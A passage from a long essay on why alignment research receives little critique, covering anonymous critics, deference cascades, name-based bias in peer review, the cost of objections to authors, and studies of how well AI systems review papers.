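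The second assessment, of the start-up Conjecture, went worse. The pair called most of its published research low-quality and made claims about its leadership that relied partly on sources they would not name. The non-technical author had not expected so much criticism, and wrote that the following days had been "pretty tough". The post had taken many weekends, and answering comments took several more hours. Some readers seemed to think the pair were trying to mislead people, and the non-technical author suspected that commenters would have worded their comments differently to a named author.

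Omega planned to assess Anthropic next. In July the pair published an introduction to the series, and at some point they announced a short break from writing criticism. Omega's profile lists only those three posts, and a reader later expressed regret that the series had not continued.

The authors did not say why they stopped, and the hostile response may not have been the main reason. The technical author had other valuable things to do, and the pair found it hard to recruit anyone for "unpaid, anonymous work that might get a lot of pushback". The series doesn't show whether lack of pay or fear of the consequences discouraged recruits more.

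Anonymity also had a drawback for the non-technical author, who felt freer to look for the truth without a reputation to protect but was sad that nobody would recognise the work. An anonymous critic avoids the 27 hours of expected loss calculated earlier but gives up any career benefit from a good critique, so anonymity makes sense only when the expected loss is larger than that benefit.

### Whether readers should trust an unsigned critique

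Another forum user objected that anonymous attacks are easy to abuse. The pair had warned readers not to assume they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. The user proposed that a small panel of trusted people from different organisations check an anonymous critic's credentials, funding and possible biases.

The objector was also anonymous. A commenter said that if people needed a throwaway account even to criticise Omega, they must be more afraid than the commenter had thought. The objector saw no inconsistency in criticising Omega anonymously, because the criticism relied on known facts and the objector was willing to undergo the same check.

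A more sympathetic reader pointed out a different problem. Because the two writers used a pseudonym, their claims could not draw on any trust they had earned in the field under their own names, and readers had nothing else to go on where the evidence was vague.

The pair replied that they considered their sources honest and would rather raise a concern on their sources' word than leave it unspoken. They had shown drafts to the organisations beforehand, and they advised anyone making an important decision to talk to people they trusted. But the series was meant to help newcomers without such contacts.

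The objection has much more force against an unnamed source's account of an unnamed meeting, which readers can't check, than against the claim that earlier attempts at Redwood's problem had failed, which any expert can check regardless of who makes it. Criticism of research, unlike criticism of the people who run an organisation, consists mostly of claims that readers can check, so anonymity weakens it less. The proposed panel would help most with claims that readers can't check, provided that critics trusted it to keep their names secret.

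### Outsiders who leave

Academics with university posts have less to fear from an alignment funder, which ought to make them useful critics. But Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a professor at MIT, has stayed away from LessWrong. In a series of Twitter posts, he complained that its community seemed designed to keep out researchers with different intellectual commitments.

His main example was his own work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a mathematical model of a machine that must help a person whose goals it doesn't fully know. He had meant it as a precise language for describing a class of alignment problems. He said critics treated it as a proposed solution and rejected it for failing to solve everything. He guessed that at least four in five professionally trained researchers who tried to engage with the site would have a similar experience.

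Habryka answered that LessWrong had more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments on the idea, and that he had spent over 50 hours on it himself. He thought the critics were responding to Stuart Russell, Hadfield-Menell's better-known co-author, who had promoted the model to the public as a solution. He added that Hadfield-Menell had never made his case on LessWrong. Hadfield-Menell replied that he had explained his case in person to many of the site's users and had seen how exhausting the site was for people who did not share its beliefs.

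Lawrence Chan, who had worked in the same research group, thought both had a point. Hadfield-Menell had explained the idea to him several times, and Chan regretted never writing it up. He thought the misunderstanding was widespread.

A hundred posts show that people were interested in the model, but not that they understood it. Conversations elsewhere, though, are poor evidence of how the forum would have treated Hadfield-Menell's own posts. His case does show a deterrent unrelated to grants. An outsider with a secure job loses little by arguing with the field but may gain even less, so a few frustrating exchanges can make it sensible to leave.

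### Why testimony cannot settle it

A blogger who criticises effective altruism at *Ineffective Altruism* described a much warmer reception in a comment under Gooen's post. Effective altruists, the blogger wrote, were continually more receptive than expected. They invited the blogger to speak at their conferences and read long, technical criticisms to the end. The blogger found them more open than many other communities, including academic ones, but had sometimes been frightened and did not claim to speak for other critics. One reader of Gooen's draft did not think discomfort was a problem at all.

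Another commenter, a philosopher who had often criticised parts of EA in public, had heard this view many times and thought that people in charge held it because they didn't see who was staying silent. People who control funding mostly work with others who agree with them and feel safe raising small objections. Those with larger disagreements say nothing, so the people in charge conclude that everybody speaks freely. The philosopher found criticising other parts of EA stressful every time, despite seeming to enjoy arguments.

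The blogger's experience and Cremer's don't indicate how common such experiences are. Suppose that 100 people each have a sound critique, and that publishing would harm the careers of 40 of them. If those 40 foresee this and keep quiet, the other 60 will publish and truthfully report that nothing bad happened. The blogger's experience fits this case. Cremer's fits a different one, in which all 100 publish, five suffer for it, and only those five write about how they were treated, so readers hear only about retaliation.

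Self-selection among critics may also lower the quality of published criticism. Gooen thought that the people who could write the best critiques generally stay quiet, while those who speak up tend to have less to lose and to know less. If he is right, published criticism is a poor guide to the criticism that people withhold.

Gooen recommended surveying people about which groups they feel comfortable criticising, with particular attention to those on the edges of the movement. His own quick polls on Twitter reached mostly his followers, and he called them very biased. A better survey would draw a random sample from authors, grantees and company staff, and would add people who had left the field and academics who had never joined it. It would ask about particular events, because general questions about comfort invite people to describe the community they would like to have:

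- In the past year, did you find a serious fault in a piece of alignment research and not publish it?
- Whose work was it: a colleague's, a funder's, an employer's or a stranger's?
- What stopped you: lack of time, doubt that you were right, having already told the author, or fear of the consequences?
- What did you think would happen if you published, and how likely did you think it was?
- If you have ever published such a criticism, what happened afterwards?

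Comparing the answers to the last two questions would show whether people exaggerate the danger, although the people who had published would still not be representative of those who had not.

People who are afraid to speak may not trust a survey either. One solution is to give half the respondents a list of four harmless reasons for not publishing, and the other half the same list plus "I was afraid of losing funding". Respondents report how many reasons apply to them, but not which ones. If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 1.7, about 20 per cent of people were afraid of losing funding. The survey would also need to collect some of the withheld critiques, remove the authors' names, and have experts judge whether they were sound. If most were mistaken, the field would have lost little because they weren't published.

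## The case that famous names are trusted and checking earns no prestige

A researcher with a free week and no fear of retaliation may still not criticize a well-known paper. She may assume that a respected author got it right and never look for a mistake, or she may find one and not write it up because she expects a correction to do nothing for her standing. Many people who complain about status in alignment research believe both happen.

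### How sensible readers can agree on a mistake

Deference means adopting a view because a respected person holds it, without checking the reasons. Economists model how it spreads as an **information cascade**, in which people set aside their own judgement because the choices of those before them seem to outweigh it. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the idea with the example of an academic paper under review. A referee who learns that two other journals have rejected the paper has a reason to reject it too, whatever she thinks of it, so a good paper could become unpublishable.

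The same thing can happen in favour of a bad paper. Suppose readers decide one after another whether the lie detector from the earlier sections is good enough to monitor products, and each begins by thinking either answer equally likely. Each reader studies the paper, forms a private judgement that is right 70 per cent of the time, and then announces a verdict. Later readers see the verdicts but not the reasons. A reader whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with her own judgement.

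- Reader 1 announces what she thinks.
- Reader 2 does the same. If he disagrees with reader 1, the two judgements cancel out and he goes with his own.
- If the first two agree, reader 3 follows them even if she disagrees, because two judgements outweigh one. Her verdict reveals nothing about what she thought, so reader 4 is in the same position, and so is everyone after that.
- If the first two disagree, reader 3 starts afresh.

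The first two readers are both right 49 per cent of the time and both wrong 9 per cent of the time. In the other 42 per cent of cases they disagree, which only postpones the outcome. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 15.5 per cent. Cascades also start early, and the chance that ten readers get through without one is about 1 per cent.

| How readers reach a verdict | Chance that it is wrong |
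|---|---|
| One reader alone | 30% |
| In turn, with the first reader known to be right 75% of the time | 25% |
| In turn, tossing a coin when the evidence is balanced | 24.7% |
| In turn, using their own judgement when the evidence is balanced | 15.5% |
| Majority vote of 21 readers who judge independently | 2.6% |

After 21 readers have approved the paper in turn, their approvals reflect only two people's judgements, though they may look like 21 separate endorsements. Readers in the model understand this and are only 84.5 per cent sure of the verdict, but real readers may be less careful. *Dangers of deference*, a 2022 forum post, warns that groups in which many people defer count the same evidence two, three or four times.

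The second row of the table shows the effect of a famous name. If everybody knows that reader 1 is right 75 per cent of the time, reader 2 defers to her even when he disagrees, and so does everyone else. The group is then wrong 25 per cent of the time, even though its first reader is more accurate than before. The group would gain from following her only if she were right more than 84.5 per cent of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) calls such people "fashion leaders". It notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some courts, including those of the US Navy, still do something similar.

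A cascade is also easy to break. If someone publishes a critique that is only as reliable as one reader's private judgement, the next reader who has doubts of her own will find the evidence balanced and say what she thinks. The 1992 paper contrasts this with conformity that a group enforces by punishing dissent, which small shocks do not disturb. A single sound critique should therefore change many minds if alignment researchers have merely been following one another, but few if they are afraid to disagree.

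People also rely on their own judgement more than the model assumes. In an experiment with sequences of 40 people, a cascade formed and lasted in only 8 of 116. Readers of alignment research can often see reasons as well as verdicts. If everyone could see the evidence behind earlier verdicts, a large enough group would almost certainly reach the right answer. The model therefore fits a post's vote total, or a rumour that "everyone" thinks a result is solid, much better than it fits a comment thread.

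More detailed verdicts can also help, since a reader who gives a probability reveals more than one who votes yes or no. But adding a neutral option can hide what readers think. Suppose readers score the paper 0, ½ or 1, and the penalty for a mistake is the square of its size. A reader who is 70 per cent confident faces an expected penalty of 0.3 if she chooses 0 or 1, whichever she favours, and 0.25 if she chooses ½. She therefore chooses ½ whichever way she leans, and later readers can't tell which verdict she favoured.

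### What researchers say about status

A LessWrong user warned that deference could change the standard of quality. If people can't assess alignment research well, they may start to aim for research that others recognise as good. High-status researchers then decide what counts as good, and newcomers gain status by producing that kind of work and holding the same beliefs. The user was responding to complaints from an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout. Several times, TurnTrout had persuaded someone that a premise was true and that it implied an unpopular conclusion, but the person still rejected the conclusion.

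Another commenter thought that the forums lacked machine learning's standards of rigour and gave too much weight to trends, personality and celebrity. The commenter believed researchers gain most by opening new directions, inventing terminology, using impressive mathematics and pleasing insiders. These incentives don't reward checking results. But the commenter also thought that people who consider alignment the most important problem in the world would be reluctant to distract others from better work just to advance their own careers.

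More complaints appeared in 2023, when LessWrong users answered the question *How do you feel about LessWrong these days?* One said that AI posts could get high vote totals without being very good, even on the Alignment Forum. A software developer who could not follow the technical posts wondered whether other people who could not judge them were upvoting them because the subject seemed important. Such votes would add to a post's apparent support without reflecting the voter's own judgement of it. A third user complained that comments on posts more than two weeks old often got no response, so careful ones felt wasted.

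The same thread also contained much praise. One person who worked on alignment professionally found the site far better than academia and challenged anyone to name a better alternative. Another user disliked the groupthink but valued the people who spoke up against it. Respondents chose to answer, so the thread is a poor guide to how common either experience is.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* makes this complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and whose early writing drew many people into the field. His "Death with Dignity" post expressed the view that humanity was virtually certain to die soon. The paper argues that the post contained no substantial arguments and would have had far less impact if somebody else had written it. The claim about its impact is plausible but untested. Readers who thought Yudkowsky knew the subject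 could also reasonably treat his pessimism as evidence.

Whole research areas may owe their popularity to prominent people. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. This research tries to work out what the parts inside a model do. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics in a neighbouring field, said their colleagues had taken it up for more mundane reasons, because students wanted advisers and funders wanted people to fund. Researchers may copy a famous lab because they believe it is right or because that is where the jobs are, and a cascade would explain only the first.

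### When deference makes sense

Deferring is often the right choice for the person who does it. In the model, a reader who would be right 70 per cent of the time on her own is right 84.5 per cent of the time if she follows two others who agree. She also avoids spending 20 hours on the paper. A contributor to the discussion of *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA* said that nobody, however clever, has time to form a well-considered view on everything that matters.

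One reply to *Dangers of deference* uses the term "delegation" instead. Its writer thinks delegation saves a lot of effort and probably makes people's beliefs more accurate, as long as they delegate to mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians. But until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as a fringe field, so a student who followed this advice would never have joined it.

When someone defers, the harm is to later readers, who lose an independent judgement they could have used. This is the same public-good problem that makes critiques scarce, though giving an honest opinion takes much less work than writing a critique. A field can therefore have too much deference even if each person in it defers sensibly.

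Another reply under the post suggests dividing the work by role. Researchers who want to make progress on a topic should be especially slow to defer to others on it, and should investigate when a trusted colleague holds a surprising view. Early in their careers, they may also need to hold off on deferring on many other topics to keep a broad view. Bikhchandani and colleagues show in their 2021 review that slight overconfidence can help as well. A reader who slightly overrates her own judgement improves later readers' decisions, because she says what she thinks when a more modest reader might have gone along with the crowd.

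People can also defer openly. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* offers sample statements for people who forecast when advanced AI will arrive. In one, the speaker admits to adopting Ajeya Cotra's forecast because Cotra seems to have thought about the question most. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, a post from November 2025, adds that people who have admitted to deferring can explore their doubts aloud without having to defend or change their conclusion.

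This kind of openness would prevent most of the damage in the lie-detector example. Reader 3 could say that she was following the first two readers even though her own reading had led her to the opposite view. Reader 4 would then learn as much from her as from an independent verdict, and Reader 3 would still have made the choice most likely to be right.

### One paper under two names

The complaint about Yudkowsky's post raises the question of whether people judge the same work differently when a famous person's name is on it. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested this on reviewers for a finance journal. Two members of the team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written a paper together. Smith had won the Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was early in his career and had 42. They worked at the same institute, so its reputation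 could not explain any difference in how reviewers judged them.

The journal's editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author. Reviewers who accepted received the manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on it.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision | Agreed that the data supported the conclusions |
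|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% | 58% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% | 36% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% | 21% |

The team had not posted or presented the paper anywhere, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it. They also could not win Smith's favour with a kind report, because he would not learn who they were. Huber and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a halo effect, in which a good impression of the author improves the reviewer's opinion of the work.

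The reviewers who saw Smith's name may have been right, since the experiment had no independent measure of the paper's quality and an author's record is some evidence about things a reviewer can't check. The difference in the last column is harder to defend. All the reviewers had the same data and conclusions, yet those who saw Smith's name were almost three times as likely as those who saw Inoua's to agree that the data supported the conclusions. An editor already knows that the author is famous, and asks for a review to get a second opinion on the argument.

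The team also varied the name on the invitation to review. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5 per cent agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, compared with 30.7 per cent when it named nobody and 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed were also milder than those who learned his name later. With them, Inoua no longer did significantly worse than he would have done anonymously, though Smith still did much better.

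Other studies have found smaller effects. Nihar Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, analysed a theoretical computer science conference that revealed authors' names only after reviewers had submitted their first assessments. Reviewers then changed the overall score in 7.1 per cent of reviews, and the changes were almost unrelated to the rank of the authors' institutions. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports little sign that reviewers of abstracts favoured prestigious places. An employer's prestige is a much weaker signal than a Nobel prize, which may partly explain the smaller effects. Shah's result also suggests that names matter less once reviewers have committed themselves in writing.

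### How far this applies to alignment

In some ways alignment research gives names more influence than the finance journal did. Authors sign most of their preprints and forum posts, and forum readers can also see a post's votes. Anonymous conference review comes too late to change this, because people have usually already seen the big papers on Twitter, as Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told Transformer. Unlike referees, readers don't have to write a report, so many may never think about the argument closely enough to judge it independently of the author's reputation.

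However, the finance experiment used only one manuscript and a very large gap in fame. A well-known alignment researcher has far less standing than a Nobel laureate, and their name can lower trust outside the field. David Krueger, an AI professor, wrote that unsupported claims on LessWrong had led established researchers to see its users as overconfident and ignorant. Yudkowsky's name on a paper might help it with some reviewers and hurt it with others.

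The biggest difference is that the experiment measured how harshly people judge a paper once they have agreed to review it, whereas the complaint about alignment is that famous people's work goes unchecked. The invitation results count against that complaint, because more people wanted to read the laureate's paper. Unpaid critics also criticized prize-winning machine-learning papers in detail, and a hundred LessWrong posts discussed Hadfield-Menell and Russell's model. Famous work probably gets more scrutiny than obscure work, but from readers who are more inclined to believe it. The main problem for obscure work is that few people look at it.

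LessWrong could test this by asking well-known and little-known authors to let it publish a random selection of their posts under temporary pseudonyms. After two weeks, judges who did not know who wrote each post would count the substantive objections to it, and the site would reveal the names. If famous authors' signed posts drew more comments than their pseudonymous ones but fewer sound objections per comment, the finance result would apply. Some readers would recognise an author's style, which would make any effect look smaller than it is.

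### What a correction earns

Evidence on the rewards for checking comes mainly from machine learning. Schaeffer and colleagues, who want conferences to open a track for refutations, point to two 2019 papers on adversarial examples. These are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier get them wrong. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" argued that classifiers make these mistakes because they rely on real patterns in the data that people can't see. Preetum Nakkiran replied with "Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too", which constructed adversarial examples that exploited no such pattern. Distill, a respected peer-reviewed journal, published the reply, but it has 2 per cent as many citations as the original.

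The figure makes the reply look more neglected than it was. Nakkiran's examples limited the original claim without overturning it, and a paper that opens up a topic will nearly always collect more citations than a short response. If the original had 2,000 citations, the reply would have 40, which is respectable for a few pages. It would be fairer to compare the reply's citations with those of something else Nakkiran could have written in the same time.

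At least 98 per cent of the papers that cite the original do not cite the reply, even if every paper citing the reply also cites the original. Some may have had no need to, but a student who learned the subject from those papers could easily miss that anyone had qualified the claim.

In the other case, a researcher exposed the unfair optimiser comparison only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a paper about it. That is one person's expectation, and he never tested it by submitting a paper. A short post may have been the right length for the finding, and it may have brought him some credit if Gleave is right that influence now depends on Twitter. But a hiring committee is unlikely to count the post, and a later user of the optimiser is unlikely to find it.

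Corrections can get lost even when they come from an author of the paper. Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning documents into lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. Its second author has said publicly that he could not vouch for the results, because his co-author's figures were not reproducible. This information was scattered across internet comments until two researchers pieced it together in 2023.

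Checking does sometimes earn prestige. In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and concluded that many of the reported improvements were not improvements. NeurIPS gave their paper an outstanding paper award. But they had checked a whole field and offered better statistical methods. Finding a single fault in one paper, such as a badly tuned baseline, is a much smaller job and offers no comparable route to an award.

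In the one small comparison from alignment itself, the volunteers' critique of Kokotajlo's post finished far below the post in LessWrong's vote. The critique still finished in the top third despite its misreading, so voters gave some credit for checking.

Junior researchers have the most to lose when famous names are trusted and corrections earn no credit. Schaeffer and colleagues write from experience that those who fail to reproduce a renowned lab's work can face unfair criticism and come to doubt themselves. A student in that position can't easily tell whether the mistake is hers or the lab's. If she assumes the lab must be right and says nothing, the next student to try won't know that someone has already failed.

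## The case that the field does not need more critique

Explanations based on pay, fear and prestige all assume that alignment research is missing worthwhile criticism. Rohin Shah doubted this in the comments under *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out...*, Habryka's call for reviews in January 2023. Shah had often complained that the research was conceptually confused, or that writers stated points without arguing for them, but he did not expect a review process to fix this. Buck Shlegeris felt the same about a review for the Alignment Forum.

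Shah was not very confident of his view and didn't want to discourage anyone from trying the idea. He commented mainly because Habryka's post implied that he supported it.

### Whether reviewers would see what authors miss

Shah argued that reviewers could fix confused work only if they reasoned better than its authors, which seemed unlikely. Another commenter replied that reviewers "need only tend to make different mistakes, not fewer mistakes".

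Suppose an author notices 80 of every 100 faults in a draft, and a weaker reviewer would notice only 60. If the two miss faults independently, the reviewer will catch 12 of the 20 that the author missed, and eight will reach readers. Now suppose a stronger reviewer from the author's research group would notice 85 faults, including all 80 that the author noticed. She will catch only five of the 20 that the author missed.

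Shah agreed that he had overstated his point, but he still didn't expect reviewers to catch problems. He was imagining LessWrong's annual review extended to the Alignment Forum, where he thought commenters rarely engaged with details and often knew too little machine learning to judge a paper.

The concession and the forecast are compatible, because a reviewer with different blind spots still has to understand the paper. The people most likely to make different mistakes from the author often know the least about the author's methods. Another participant in the discussion hoped for detailed comments from people with different worldviews, but wondered whether someone who studies the mathematical theory of agents could offer many on an interpretability paper.

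The volunteer reviews of 2021 give each side some support. The reviewers misread Kokotajlo's post, as Shah would have predicted, but the discussion produced Collman's coin example, which Kokotajlo took seriously. The review phase Habryka was promoting is a poorer test, because nobody can judge the quality of in-depth reviews that people didn't write.

A LessWrong team member argued that Shah and Shlegeris presumably thought they reasoned better than the writers who frustrated them, so the field did have some capable reviewers. Shah partly agreed. He had published several technical reviews in the previous six months or so, but he guessed that they were worth little to anyone except the authors. This differs from his original objection because it accepts that capable reviewers exist but suggests they may have better uses for their time.

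### Old disagreements

Shah also expected reviewers to go over "the same old cruxes and disagreements" about whether a line of work was worth doing at all, whereas he wanted them to examine the details. (A crux is a point on which a wider disagreement depends.) Prize contests similarly risk attracting entries that repeat one another.

One commenter suggested a form with separate sections for the importance of the work and for its details. Academic reviewers cover both, but Shah thought they usually spend most of their effort on the details. To judge importance, they check that the paper is new and addresses a problem their field already cares about. Alignment researchers can't judge importance so quickly. According to Shah, they have a chance of all agreeing that some work is progress only within a single school of thought.

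The commenter who had made the point about different mistakes thought the repetition showed that the field needed a better way to resolve its disagreements. They thought researchers might reasonably spend six months on nothing else. Shah guessed that he had already spent about that long on such debates, and said the difficulty was finding an approach that made progress. Someone else mentioned the MIRI Dialogues, written debates between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and people who disagreed with them. The dialogues had changed many readers' minds, but not the participants'.

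A familiar argument can be useful to people who haven't heard it, even if it bores a specialist such as Shah. His objection applies best to reviews that judge a whole research programme. It is a weak objection to the critique of the lie detector, which concerns how the experimenters got the model to lie. Shah himself thought it could be good to point out which technical claims in a piece of work were controversial.

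### Ten times the work

Shah estimated that publishing the feedback he gave authors in private would take perhaps ten times as much work. He would have to make it understandable to people with very different backgrounds, and he would hold himself to a higher standard, which he thought was right.

If a private note takes two hours, the public version takes 20, and the extra 18 hours mostly benefit other readers. For the extra work to be worthwhile, each reader would have to save at least 3.6 minutes if there are 300 readers, or 54 minutes if there are 20. Shah could therefore be right about most forum posts and wrong about a paper that hundreds of people rely on.

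Shah also said he finds it far easier to decide how much to change his mind when a detailed review has pointed out where the evidence is stronger or weaker than it looks. He compared this to debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. A good review lets the reader act as the judge without also having to do the opposing debater's work. He had not thought much about whether this benefit would justify the reviewer's time.

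### What an objection costs the author

Criticism takes up authors' time too. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), Habryka guessed that answering a critical comment to most readers' satisfaction takes about five times as long as writing one. He was explaining his three-year ban of Achmiz, a prolific LessWrong commenter who pressed authors for definitions, examples and evidence on all kinds of subjects.

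In Habryka's account, such a critic risks very little. The critic can ask a question, reject the answer and leave at any time, while the author feels obliged to keep replying. Fewer people vote on each successive reply, so after about three rounds a few very active users decide which side appears to have the site's support. Habryka compared the effect to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by sending it more requests than it can handle. He thought authors who went through this would probably not post again.

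Authors were free to ignore Achmiz, but Habryka thought this rarely worked, because Achmiz's comments implied that a writer who left a simple question unanswered deserved to look ignorant. Authors could also block him from their own posts, but Habryka said Achmiz accused people who did so of bad faith.

Yet Habryka acknowledged that Achmiz had also helped make the site rigorous. Some users told him that LessWrong forced them to work out their arguments properly. Others found posting unrewarding because commenters harshly criticized some minor point. When Habryka asked how people had formed either impression, he often found that Achmiz's comments had contributed to it.

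Zack M. Davis, a friend of Achmiz who has written more than 100 LessWrong posts, defended him in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026). Davis considers the effort ratio irrelevant because questions are usually easier to ask than to answer, and an author who wants to find the truth should welcome free help in checking a claim. He adds that readers can vote down a bad question, and that they don't think less of famous authors for having more critics than unknown authors do.

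Davis then checked the claim that Achmiz had discouraged authors. Habryka had named five, including himself, and mentioned dozens of others. One of them, Scott Alexander, told Davis that he couldn't remember any personal experience with Achmiz, though he later said he basically trusted Habryka. Another, Jacob Falkovich, had written in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz had "flipped entirely to become positive". But Duncan Sabien had withheld a post because of Achmiz, and Elizabeth Van Nostrand thought it would be good if Achmiz left. Davis regarded Sabien as the only unambiguous case. He also argued that a site-wide ban was unnecessary because authors could already block Achmiz, as eight had done.

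Davis is right that the effort ratio has no bearing on whether an objection is correct, but it limits how many objections an author can answer. If ten people each spend 12 minutes on a comment, the author has ten hours of work by Habryka's ratio. Even an author who answers only the good objections has to read all ten to find them. Votes help identify the good ones only when the voters understand the subject. Davis's enquiries weaken the claim about discouraged authors, although people who have left a site are harder to find than people who stayed.

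Habryka's ratio describes quick comments and probably doesn't apply to careful critique. The team behind the lie detector would not need 100 hours to answer a critique that took 20 hours to write. They could accept the point in a sentence or run the experiment the critic proposed. Raymond Arnold, the LessWrong moderator who posts as Raemon, tended to find Achmiz's first couple of comments worthwhile but objected to the long discussions that followed. The burden on authors is therefore a good reason to want fewer careless objections, but it is a weak argument against careful critique.

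### When AI improves the reviewer's prose

AI makes objections even easier to produce, which has given sceptics a new argument. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) argues that AI makes "competent-looking judgment" abundant but leaves attention scarce. If this is right, funders who pay for critiques will be buying something the field will soon have in excess. The scarce work will be deciding which critiques are sound and acting on them.

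*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments with AI in peer review. It tested whether AI could help human reviewers at ICLR 2025 write better reviews; the AI gave feedback on the reviews and didn't criticise the papers itself. The researchers randomly divided the submissions into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews would be eligible for feedback. About an hour after a reviewer posted an eligible review, the system checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It then sent the reviewer private suggestions, which they could ignore. Each review took about a minute to process and cost about 50 cents.

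Reviewers revised 26.6 per cent of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback and 9.4 per cent of those in the control group. Thakkar and colleagues estimate that reviewers adopted 12,222 of the suggestions, or about one in six. In the feedback group, authors' replies to reviewers were 6 per cent longer than in the control group, and the reviewers' answers were 5.5 per cent longer. The acceptance rate was 32.3 per cent for papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

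Two researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 per cent of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had chosen reviews whose writers adopted more than 60 per cent of the suggestions they received. The result shows that the suggestions improved reviews when reviewers adopted them, but most reviewers did not.

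The system was not meant to add new criticisms. It also rarely pointed out that reviewers had misunderstood a paper, because its designers wanted it to do so only when the misunderstanding was certain. The trial is good evidence that AI can get people to state their objections more fully, but little evidence about whether those objections were right.

### How good AI's own objections are

AI now writes complete critiques too. AAAI, a large AI conference, added one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in full review for its 2026 meeting. The founders of the planned Alignment journal describe the results in an overview of AI tools for peer review. The reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and conference staff rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. They thought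 the AI overemphasized minor issues and was poor at judging novelty and importance. Only 13.8 per cent said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

A survey measures what people think of a review, and a wrong objection can still persuade them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 expert scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence.

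| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. About a quarter of their points matched nothing any human reviewer had raised. Kim and colleagues limited each AI review to five criticisms, while human reviewers could make as many as they liked. They consider this a stricter test for the AI, but the limit may have helped it, because a reviewer with only five points to make has a reason to leave out trivial ones.

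Most of the false criticisms arose because the models lacked knowledge of a specialised field's customs, lost track of material spread across a long paper and its supplements, or exaggerated minor problems. Developers have since replaced all three models with stronger ones, so current systems may well do better.

Researchers have tested how many known errors AI can find in papers. On SPOT, a 2025 test built from 91 confirmed errors in published papers, the best model found 21.1 per cent, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026). Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reported much higher scores in November. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93.

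Some of the improvement may be due to the test, since a planted error could be easier to find than one that authors and referees had missed. Litvak also did not measure false alarms. A system could score well by objecting to everything, and the paper's author would have to sort through the objections.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, in which Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Critics of alignment research often have to notice what a paper lacks. The critic of the lie detector noticed that the team had never tested it on a lie the model told without being instructed to. A model might well catch this too, since the paper would describe how the team prompted the lies, but a missing control experiment is harder to spot than a miscalculated percentage.

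AI also has trouble judging how much a fault matters. The Unjournal's *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation* describes early comparisons of AI critiques with those of experts The Unjournal pays to assess economics and policy research. On a paper about forest regrowth, the AI appeared to raise most of the experts' main concerns, yet it rated the paper at the 87th percentile, while the experts rated it at the 50th. On a child-development paper, the experts asked whether a questionnaire was valid in India, while the AI focused on statistical methods.

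AI is therefore already good at finding a specific mistake, quoting the passage and explaining the problem. It also checks more of a paper than a busy reviewer would. It is less reliable at noticing what is missing, knowing what specialists take for granted and weighing one fault against another. None of these tests used the essays and conceptual arguments that Shah found confused, so the tests are weak evidence about how well AI would criticise those.

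### Whether several AI reviewers are better than one

The reply to Shah depended on reviewers making different mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared reviewers' points in pairs and found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21 per cent of the time, against about 3 per cent for two humans. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83 per cent of what human reviewers had commented on, but made only 46 per cent of their criticisms. An author who got three AI reviewers instead of three human ones would receive comments on most of the same parts of the paper but miss about half of the humans' objections.

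Litvak's results are more encouraging about combining systems, since the group caught 22 more errors than its best member. The two findings are compatible, because AI reviewers can repeat one another much more than humans do and still each find something new. But a field that relied entirely on AI reviewers would lose many of the objections that only people raise.

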